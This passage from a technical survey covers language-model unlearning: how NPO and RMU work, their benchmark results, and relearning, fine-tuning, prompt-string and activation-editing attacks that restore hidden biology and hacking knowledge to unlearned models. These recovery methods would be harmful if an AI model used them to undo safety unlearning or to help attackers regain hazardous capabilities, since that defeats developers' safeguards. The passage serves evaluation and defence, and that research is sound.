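Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget term so that it weakens as it succeeds. It comes from direct preference optimisation, a way of training assistants on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Zhang and colleagues treated each forget-set text as the rejected answer in such a pair and dropped the preferred answer. Let r be the probability the model now gives a forget-set text, divided by the probability the original model gave it. Then

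L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1. As the model becomes less likely to produce the text, r falls towards 0, and so does the loss, which can go no lower.

NPO's gradient for each text is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. With β = 1, w starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the text is ten times less likely and 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. The updates then come mostly from texts whose probability has fallen less. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.77 at a hundredfold reduction, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to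 the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

The TOFU benchmark measures forgetting with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the deleted authors. A p-value above 0.05, meaning no clear difference between the two, counted as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's general performance. With carefully chosen weights on the retain term, it passed even when the model had to forget 90% of them.

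They were surprised to find that giving the retain term more weight, from 0 up to 2, improved forgetting as well as retention. Forgetting got worse only beyond 2. They suspect that the retain term preserved the pattern of a good answer while NPO removed the particular facts, so the model produced fluent wrong answers, much as a model that had never read about the author would. The retain set can help in this way when it shares a form but no content with the forget set. TOFU's fictional authors meet this condition because they were invented separately, so keeping one tells the model nothing about another. Deep learning and statistics don't meet it because they overlap in content.

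Fluent wrong answers could also be a problem in practice. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO doesn't require the developer to specify a replacement for the unlearned answer. An engineer asking about a failing training run would notice gibberish immediately, but might act on a confident suggestion for the wrong optimiser setting.

### RMU

Gradient ascent and NPO both work on the model's predictions, while RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations partway through the model. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model so that forget-set text produces useless activations at one chosen layer.

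Before training, the developer draws a random direction u, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout. The developer also chooses a size c. Write h(t) for the activations at the chosen layer on token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) for the activations of a frozen copy of the original. The loss has two terms:

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

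L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The double bars denote distance. The forget term shrinks as activations on forget-set text approach the arbitrary point c·u, whatever the text is about, and the retain term grows as activations on retain-set text drift from their original values. The weight α sets the trade-off between scrambling the first set of activations and preserving the second.

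Each update runs a batch of forget-set text and a batch of retain-set text through the model, measures both distances and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total. For Zephyr, Li and colleagues used layer 7, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They adjusted weights only in layers 5 to 7 and tried at most 500 updates, so the procedure takes far less compute than pretraining. For the larger models Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, they set c to 300. Values of c and α that work for one model don't reliably carry over to another. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant that sets c from the size of the activations on forget-set text.

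The biology forget set consisted of the research papers behind the WMDP questions. For the hacking forget set, the team searched GitHub by keyword and kept only passages that another language model rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for detailed offensive content. They also assembled retain sets on general biology and ordinary programming, but used Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. Related text tended to teach the model the forgotten material again.

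### The original results

Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biology and hacking knowledge together from three open models. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP hacking | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
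| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The team also tried three older methods on Zephyr, including LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent. LLMU lowered the biology score only to 59.5% but cut the MMLU score to 44.7%. It also reduced the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.00, while RMU reduced it only to 7.10.

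The overall MMLU scores understate the damage, though, because they average 57 subjects, and two can drop sharply with little effect on the result. Virology accuracy fell to chance in two of the models, and Yi lost 38 points on computer security. The questions in these subjects are introductory ones that a nurse or an IT administrator might ask, and Li and colleagues say that RMU "unlearns too much".

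They also ran RMU on three ordinary academic subjects, which may be a better guide to AI development than virology is. Removing law from Zephyr lowered its accuracy on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics had a smaller effect on econometrics, lowering accuracy from 45.6% to 41.2%. Removing physics lowered accuracy on college and high-school mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%. Guessing scores 25%, so Zephyr lost more than half of its margin over guessing. Machine learning depends on mathematics at least as heavily as physics does, so removing it may also harm mathematics. Zephyr was so weak at mathematics to begin with that this result is only a hint, and the experiment would be worth repeating with a model that is better at mathematics.

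Two checks suggested that the hazardous knowledge was hard to recover. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for strings of characters that jailbreak a model made the original Yi answer a biology question and a hacking question within 50 steps each, but the unlearned Yi was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. Even so, the researchers conceded that a method that changes only three layers perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

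Their own fine-tuning experiment, which used an earlier version of the method called CUT, supports the same conclusion. CUT pushed a model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. The researchers applied it to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, and then fine-tuned the model on the hacking forget set until the loss levelled off. Its score on the WMDP hacking questions recovered. They concluded that the method does not reduce the risk from models whose weights are public, but argued that a company serving a model over the internet can avoid the problem by unlearning as the last step before release.

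This was the first sign of a weakness that later relearning experiments confirmed. But without a comparison model that had never learned the material, the result can't show whether Mistral had retained the material or learned it again from scratch.

### When both sets use the same activations

An invented example shows the simple cause of the damage to virology and jurisprudence. Suppose a developer uses RMU to remove a model's knowledge of deep learning. The forget set is deep-learning papers, and the retain set is statistics textbooks and ordinary code. Suppose also that the chosen layer represents only two features of a sentence. Feature G is present when the text is about adjusting numbers step by step to reduce an error, as in deep learning, regression and any script that fits a curve. Feature T is present only when the text is about transformers.

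Let g be the distance that fine-tuning shifts the activations along the random direction u when G is present, and t the same for T. Both start at 0, and the target for forget-set text is 10. Take three sentences:

- a forget-set sentence about choosing the step size, which contains only G
- a forget-set sentence about a transformer's layers, which contains only T
- a retain-set sentence about fitting a regression, which contains only G

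The loss is then

L = (g − 10)² + (t − 10)² + α·g².

The retain set doesn't constrain t, so training moves it to 10 and completely scrambles the transformer sentence. But g appears in both terms of the loss, which is lowest at g = 10/(1 + α).

| α | Shift g | Step-size sentence falls short of its target by | Regression sentence moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

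The last two columns always add up to 10, so whatever value of α the developer chooses, the model keeps some knowledge about step sizes, loses some knowledge about regression, or both.

The choice of retain set matters just as much. If the developer uses Wikipedia articles that never mention regression, the retain term for G disappears and training moves g to 10. The loss reaches zero, but the model can no longer handle regression. Something similar probably happened to virology. If the developer instead adds plenty of statistics text and sets α high, g stays near 0 and the model keeps its knowledge of step sizes. This fits the finding that RMU worked worse with related retain text.

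A real layer has thousands of numbers and can draw on context, so the conflict is rarely this severe. If the step-size sentence also mentions graphics processors and validation loss, training can tie the shift to those words and leave the regression sentence unchanged. But the scrambling then depends on those words being present, so a user who described a failing training run as a regression problem might still get a good answer.

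Shkabrii and colleagues taught a small Llama model the occupation and university major of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. Each question had eight possible answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing, but it also cut accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, even after the researchers tuned it over different layers and settings.

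They trace this to the forget term, which measures the average squared distance of the forget-set activations from a target. That average equals the squared distance of the activations' mean from the target plus their spread around the mean. To make the term small, RMU has to remove the spread too, so every forget-set text ends up with the same activations, and later layers can't distinguish the texts. Since questions about a person's job and degree both begin with the same name, the model loses the degrees along with the jobs.

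Their own method, PINT, has a less drastic aim. It trains the model so that its final-layer activations on forget-set text carry as little information as possible about the next token, but can otherwise differ from text to text. It removed knowledge of the occupations about as well as RMU and kept the majors at 97%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it lowered accuracy on the WMDP hacking questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and overall MMLU accuracy by only 0.2 points.

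So some of the conflict comes from RMU and not from the knowledge itself. How much a better method would help remove AI-development knowledge depends on how that knowledge overlaps with what the model should keep. Whether someone is a manager is unrelated to whether she studied physics, so a sufficiently precise method can delete one fact and keep the other. But the explanation of why too large a step overshoots is the same in deep learning and in regression, and no loss function can both remove that explanation and keep it. PINT's result is encouraging for facts that few other fields use, such as which part of a transformer tends to become unstable.

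### What the random direction does

Pushing activations towards a random point removes a model's knowledge of biology. CUT was based on the idea that the direction should mean something, but Li and colleagues dropped that idea when further tests showed that the direction hardly mattered. CUT worked because it made the activations in an early layer very large, which made them difficult for the later layers to process.

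*Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU as filling the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, with noise that blocks the model's access to the target knowledge. If so, filling it with a meaningful direction instead should block access just as well, and the direction's meaning should show up in the model's behaviour.

To test this, they looked for directions that correspond to particular concepts. For truthfulness, they collected true and false answers to questions, recorded the activations, trained a classifier to separate them, and used the classifier's weights as the direction. They then ran unlearning on Zephyr, adding a multiple of this direction to the original activations on forget-set text. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, close to the 25.6% from a random direction. The model also became more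 truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, its accuracy at picking the one true answer rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, compared with 38.4% for the random direction.

A direction running from negative to positive sentiment had an equally specific effect. Zephyr correctly recognised 82.5% of negative sentences in a sentiment test before unlearning but only 43.9% afterwards, although its WMDP score was about the same as with a random direction. The forget set was about biology and hacking, so the shift had spread to text on other subjects. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell slightly in the sentiment runs, from 58.4% to between 54.8% and 55.8%.

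Another of their experiments supports the idea that the size of the change matters. They removed the part of the activations that lay along a random direction, instead of adding that direction. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to anything the model uses, so this removed very little, and Zephyr's WMDP score fell only to 50.2%.

On this account, RMU mostly teaches a model to disrupt its own processing when it recognises a subject. When text resembles the forget set, a few early layers add a large, irrelevant signal that the later layers can't process. The weights in those later layers don't change, so any facts they store are presumably still there. The model also has to recognise the subject to trigger the disruption, so at least some knowledge of the subject survives in the layers before it.

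This is another reason to include code and logs in a forget set on AI development. A model that had unlearned only from papers might produce nonsense when asked to explain an optimiser in academic prose, but still read a crash log well, because a log doesn't look much like a paper. It may also take less training to reverse this reaction than to relearn a subject. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to RMU's updates lying largely along the directions in which activations already vary most, where further training can easily undo them.

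## Recovering the knowledge by further training

If RMU mostly trains a model to disrupt its own processing, a little more training should undo that. Since 2024, several research groups have tested this by fine-tuning unlearned models and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns.

If an unlearned model regains knowledge quickly, unlearning may not have removed it. Suppose the model answers 300 of 1,000 difficult questions correctly, then 600 after training on ten short texts that contain none of the answers. The texts can't have supplied the 300 additional answers, so the weights probably still held them.

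This inference can fail in several ways. The relearning text may contain the answers, or facts that imply them. Fine-tuning may teach the model how to take the test, which raises its score without adding knowledge of the subject. A model that retains knowledge of the rest of biology may also learn virology quickly. Testers can't rule out these explanations without the kind of comparison model that Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment lacked. Slow relearning is ambiguous too, because some removal methods are designed to make fine-tuning harder, and a badly damaged model learns everything slowly.

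### The held-out fact test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids most of these problems. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. If unlearning has removed it, then in a world where the answer was 1949, the weights after unlearning would look the same, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

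I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the true answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that the model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another, and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the unlearned model on T, and test it on V. Because the facts are independent, training on T can't teach the model the facts in V. If it still answers questions about V correctly, the unlearning had only hidden those facts, and training on T made them accessible again.

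They used four datasets:

- Years, a list of major twentieth-century events and their dates
- MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, sorted into ten categories with little in common
- WMDP-Deduped, a filtered set of 785 biology and hacking questions from WMDP
- Random Birthdays, invented names with random years of birth, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning

Each dataset had five groups of 157 questions. Four groups (628 questions) served as T and the fifth as V. For MMLU, each group was a category, and the five remaining categories formed the retain set. Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

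Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference, and a third method that trains the model on sentences stating wrong answers. They tuned each one so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and the final test, because a model that has lost a fact should have lost it in every format. They tried six learning rates for retraining, kept the one that gave the best accuracy on V, and averaged the results over two choices of V. Picking the best rate slightly favours the attacker, which is reasonable in a security test.

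RMU and gradient difference both lowered accuracy more than training on wrong answers did. After retraining on T, accuracy on V returned almost to its original level for all three methods on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. It was at least 88% in every case.

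On the Years dataset, retraining restored most of the forgotten dates even when RMU was applied strongly enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%. The need to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the methods failed to remove these facts.

Random Birthdays gave a different result, as Roger later acknowledged in a correction. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts a model learns by fine-tuning are less deeply ingrained and easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, results on TOFU's invented authors also overstate how well unlearning works.

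They also checked whether the test would work on a model that hides some birthdays but not others. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze those layers, so the facts stored in them stayed intact, and trained the second half to unlearn some people's birthdays while keeping other people's. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

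The test can still miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering one fact would then leave the others hidden. A high score on V is therefore strong evidence that the facts were hidden, but a low score is weaker evidence that they are gone.

### What a recovery rate means

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 65% on V before unlearning and 25% afterwards, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Retraining on T raises its score to 60%, while the original model still scores 65% after the same retraining. The recovery rate is 60/65, or 92%.

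But a model that knew nothing would also score 25%, so only 40 of the original 65 points reflect knowledge. Retraining restored 35 of those 40 points:

(60 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 35/40 = 87.5%.

The two measures move further apart when less comes back.

| Accuracy on V after retraining | Share of the original accuracy | Share of the part above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 87.5% |
| 45% | 69% | 50% |
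| 25% | 38% | 0% |

The 88% that Deeb and Roger report is a share of raw accuracy. For a model that began at 65%, it would mean a score of about 57%, or 80% of the original accuracy above chance, so most of the knowledge had still survived. Adjusting for chance matters more for the birthdays. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate below 35% means that the retrained model did only slightly better than guessing.

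Sampling error also adds uncertainty. Deeb and Roger put their margin of error at up to 5.5 points, so a measured 60% could be anything from 54.5% to 65.5%. In the example, the share recovered above chance could then be anywhere from 74% to 100%.

### Relearning from text that omits the answers

Someone who steals or downloads a model is unlikely to have the developer's forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a person could bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning on harmless public text, a method they call benign relearning. Their attacker can fine-tune the model directly or through a company's fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor any text that answers the test questions.

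In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then fine-tuned it on material about the same authors that left out certain book titles, and checked whether it could produce those titles. In another, they made a version of Llama 2 unlearn the Harry Potter books and retrained it on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When the unlearning had been light, the models produced the missing title or name more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made recovery harder.

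To test recovery of hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions that a model had unlearned, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write general background paragraphs from those articles. They checked that the paragraphs didn't directly answer any of the test questions. After fine-tuning on this text, the model answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr model, before unlearning, averaged 5.92.

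| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These figures come from models unlearned with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Recovery also worked when unlearning changed all the weights, though Hu and colleagues think LoRA makes it easier. The scores probably exaggerate how much knowledge returned, because GPT-4 rated the answers for relevance, and an unlearned model that produces gibberish can gain several points just by writing fluently about biology again. For a model unlearned with RMU, Hu and colleagues could easily restore performance on multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences.

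A toy experiment suggests why fine-tuning on related text can restore unlearned knowledge. Researchers trained Llama 2 to recite lists of first names in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark", made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". If the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, the model produced it in every test after 17 training steps. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. The success rate was 20% after relearning on lists of English women's names and 9% after relearning on gibberish. Restoring one item seems to also restore others that the model had learned to associate with it, more often when the association was stronger.

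A few months later, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a small amount of text is enough to recover the knowledge. They compared Zephyr models unlearned with RMU and with NPO against one they had only trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

| WMDP biology accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
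|---|---|---|---|
| Before any recovery attempt | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Łucki and colleagues describe the ten examples as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. They came from WMDP's retain set, which covers general biology, so "neighbouring" would be more accurate. Even so, ten examples can't contain much of the recovered knowledge, since RMU's gain of almost 32 points amounts to about 400 more correct answers.

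RMU was no harder to reverse than ordinary refusal training, which supports Roger's view that the two work in much the same way. NPO was the hardest to reverse, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO also did more damage, lowering the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. Training on 1,000 retain-set examples fully reversed all three methods.

### Fine-tuning as a stress test

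Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3, producing 65 unlearned models, and attacked each in 11 ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The table shows the original model and the best version from each of five methods. The last column gives scores out of 10 on a conversation test.

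| Model | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods. Of the eight methods, only Tamper Attack Resistance, which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning, stayed below 57%, and the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

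The prompt attacks were far less successful, and none raised any of the eight best versions above 39%. Unlearning may therefore offer reasonable protection for a model that people can use only through chat, even when it offers very little for a model they can download.

Che and colleagues recommend testing models by tampering with them, even to developers who never intend to release their weights. A developer can't try every possible prompt, so the worst behaviour found by prompting is only a lower limit on what a model can be made to do. In these experiments fine-tuning brought back more knowledge than the best prompt attacks, and models that were more vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might do. The correlation between the two vulnerabilities was found across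 versions of a single 8-billion-parameter model, so it may not hold for much larger ones.

### When the test teaches the answers

By 2025 most researchers had concluded that unlearning was shallow. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence for this was weaker than it looked, because the tests often add information to the model and their results depend heavily on how the tester reads the answers.

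The researchers used Phi-1.5 to show that fine-tuning can add information. The model came out before the TOFU dataset, so it can't have contained anything about the dataset's 200 invented authors. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on others they had held back. Its accuracy rose significantly. If the model had been through unlearning, a tester would have concluded that fine-tuning had recovered knowledge it still contained.

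Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the dataset. For example, the correct options in machine-written questions may sound different from the wrong ones. The model could also have learned real facts from one question that helped it with another, since there were ten questions about each author, unless the split kept each author's questions together. Both explanations are reasons to run the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the knowledge.

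Prompts can carry information too. Łucki and colleagues had used a search to find a string of about 100 tokens that raised RMU's score to 53.9% when placed before any question. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to specify the right option for 55% of some 1,300 questions. So the string could in principle have contained the answers. To show that this can happen in practice, they trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used it to find a similar string from seven questions. Placing this string before the questions raised the original small model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

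The calculation shows only that the string could have held the answers. Łucki and colleagues used six questions in their search, and it is hard to see how these could have put hundreds of other answers into the string. However, the search also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original model's, and some information might have leaked into the string that way. The second experiment does show that a string like this can raise the score of a model that has unlearned nothing.

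The other part of the objection concerns multiple-choice tests. A tester can check which letter, from A to D, the model gives the highest probability, or which of the four answers it does when they are written out in full. After fine-tuning, the RMU and NPO models tended to return to their original accuracy when scored by letter, but they didn't recover in the same way when scored by the text of the answer, and the NPO models did particularly badly. With the string for RMU, the model also scored higher by letter, at 53.9%, than when it had to write its answer, at 26.3%.

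These problems can also make unlearning look better than it is. Relearning took fewer examples when the text used for it had the same format as the unlearning text, so a tester who tries to restore the knowledge with academic papers may fail only because the developer used quiz questions for unlearning. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information a test could add, and report results in several formats. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, found that the field still had no common standard.

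Deeb and Roger had already run the control that Feng and colleagues call for, at least on the birthdays. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached only 31.2% accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T. RMU's high recovery rate on the same dataset is therefore good evidence that it had hidden the birthdays. Years and WMDP-Deduped had no such comparison model, so the conclusion there depends on the facts being independent. That assumption seems safe for the dates, since knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help a model work out the year of a coronation. But all of these scores come from multiple-choice questions, so the objection about formats still applies.

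Hu and colleagues' test with book titles avoids both objections. The relearning text omitted the titles, so the model could not have learned them from it, and the model had to write them out, so it is unlikely to have guessed them. The rise in their ratings of biology answers is less convincing, because greater fluency could explain part of it.

Łucki and colleagues' result for RMU looks sound too, mainly because they also obtained it without training. They removed one direction from the activations at each layer while the model ran, which raised its accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. They found those directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, but when they used only the unlearned model, they still reached between 52.5% and 54.6%. Their figures for NPO are more doubtful, because recovery depended more on scoring by letter for NPO than for the other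 methods.

Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers that included text from the forget set, so their results can't show whether the models recovered knowledge still in their weights or learned it again from the papers. The difference matters for working out what the weights contain, but much less to a developer deciding whether to publish a model, since an attacker gets a model with the knowledge either way.

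### Telling forgetting from damage

A model may regain nothing from relearning because the knowledge is gone, because unlearning never removed anything, or because unlearning badly damaged the model. The newest of these evaluations, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026), distinguishes these cases by measuring where unlearning changed the model.

Their measure records how strongly the prediction error on a set of texts depends on each weight. For weight i it is

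F_i = average over the texts of (∂L/∂θ_i)²,

where L is the prediction error. They compute these values before and after unlearning and express the overall change as a percentage. They do this for the forget-set text, for neighbouring text that the model should keep, such as ordinary biology, and for general text from Wikipedia. The pattern of changes assigns each model to one of four classes. The table gives the results for methods that they used to remove WMDP's biology and hacking knowledge from Llama 3.1, with the accuracy that each class regained in a relearning attack.

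| Class | Where the model changed | Methods | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Less than 1.5% on every kind of text | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Partially localised | More on forget-set text than on neighbouring text | RMU | 27.4 |
| Collateral dominant | At least as much on neighbouring text | Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Globally destructive | Nearly as much, or more, on general text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

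Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing on the forgotten subjects and badly damaged its general ability, so there was little left to restore. A tester who looked only at the last column might mistake this for permanent removal of the knowledge. With the methods in the first row, the model also regained nothing, but only because they hadn't made it forget anything.

For RMU, recovery seems to have been almost complete. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on the forgotten subjects by 55% of its original value, leaving the model at chance, which implies a starting accuracy of around 56%. RMU cut accuracy by 48%, or about 27 points, and relearning restored 27.4 points. By the same calculation, Adaptive-RMU, a variant that adjusts the size of RMU's push, cut accuracy by about 30 points, and relearning restored 30.2.

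Ataee and Triantafillou report that the more a model changed on forget-set text, the more it tended to gain from relearning (a rank correlation of 0.65 across 11 models). The correlation may be weak evidence of how the knowledge was hidden, since a model can regain only what it has lost, and the methods that changed the model most may just have lowered its accuracy more. They add that their measure doesn't show whether knowledge is gone.

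Ataee and Triantafillou ran the relearning attack on only one model, which had 8 billion parameters, and a method's class can vary from model to model. RMU, for example, counted as partially localised on the Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr, and it left the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 almost unchanged. Even on Llama 3.1, it changed the model nearly as much on neighbouring text (6.0%) as on forget-set text (7.1%). Still, the rapid recovery that researchers found in 2024 persisted in 2026. Ataee and Triantafillou also cite two other papers from 2026. Siddiqui and colleagues recovered knowledge by fine-tuning on retain-set text, and Bakman and colleagues needed only a single fine-tuning step.

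### Relearning how to build AI

None of these experiments removed AI-development knowledge, so how their results apply to it can only be inferred. The most obvious difference is that text for relearning is easier to find. Hu and colleagues went to some trouble to find harmless text that was close enough to the hazardous subject, whereas someone restoring a model's knowledge of machine learning could use textbooks, lecture notes, public code and research papers, many of which contain the exact answers.

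Removal could still be worthwhile if recovering the knowledge took a long, expensive training run instead of 16 steps, but the evidence on current methods gives little reason to expect this for published facts. Even then, a well-funded group that wants a model that can do AI research might pay for the longer run.

Recovery could also happen by accident. Training on ten examples of general biology was enough to bring back most of what RMU had hidden. The equivalents for AI development are statistics and ordinary programming, so a bank that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own forecasting code might restore some of the model's machine-learning knowledge. Anyone who offers such a model for fine-tuning should retest it after some typical customer fine-tuning jobs.

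It is less certain how easily further training restores skills. Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, because skills are hard to divide into independent pieces. A model might recover the definition of an optimiser after a few training steps but take much longer to become good at fixing a failing training run. Or it might recover both at once, if unlearning had only taught it to produce nonsense whenever it recognised the subject.

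A better experiment for skills would compare three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one pretrained without machine-learning data. Researchers would fine-tune all three on increasing amounts of public machine-learning text, testing them on broken training runs at each step. If the unlearned model improved no faster than the one that had never learned the subject, the unlearning had removed the skills. Researchers would also need to check that these two models could learn an unrelated subject equally well, since a damaged model would improve slowly even if it still had the skills.

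Unpublished engineering knowledge is the only part of the subject well suited to the held-out fact test. A laboratory could unlearn a set of arbitrary internal results, such as which of two settings failed in a particular run, then fine-tune the model on public papers and test it on those results. The answers aren't in the papers, so any that came back must have been in the weights. Unlearning that only hides knowledge would also do the most harm here, because someone who stole the model could recover the laboratory's secrets by training it on text that anyone can download. Hu and colleagues' recovered book titles are the closest existing evidence that this could happen, although the titles were invented and a small model had learned them by fine-tuning.

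## What stays inside a model after unlearning

Relearning experiments leave some doubt about whether an unlearned model kept the target knowledge, because fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as uncover it. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for residue, which is target knowledge they can still detect or use in the model without training it further. They can examine the probabilities the model gives to whole answers, train a separate classifier on its activations, or compare those activations with the original model's.

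### Scoring the answer instead of the letter

To do well on a multiple-choice test scored by letter, a model must recall the answer and match it to the right letter. Unlearning can disrupt the matching without removing the fact. For example, when asked which optimiser keeps running averages of both the gradients and their squares, an unlearned model might give A, B, C and D almost equal probability, yet still assign a much higher probability to the continuation "Adam" than to "plain gradient descent".

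A tester can check for this by taking the letters away and computing how probable the model finds the text of each answer. For a question x and an answer made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, a common score is the average log-probability

s(a) = (1/n) × Σ log π(aᵢ | x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to a token after everything before it. Dividing by n matters. Suppose the right answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and a wrong answer has two with 0.15 each. The total probabilities are 0.0081 and 0.0225, so the wrong answer wins just by being shorter. Per token, the right answer wins easily. Two testers can therefore disagree about the same model because they score answers differently.

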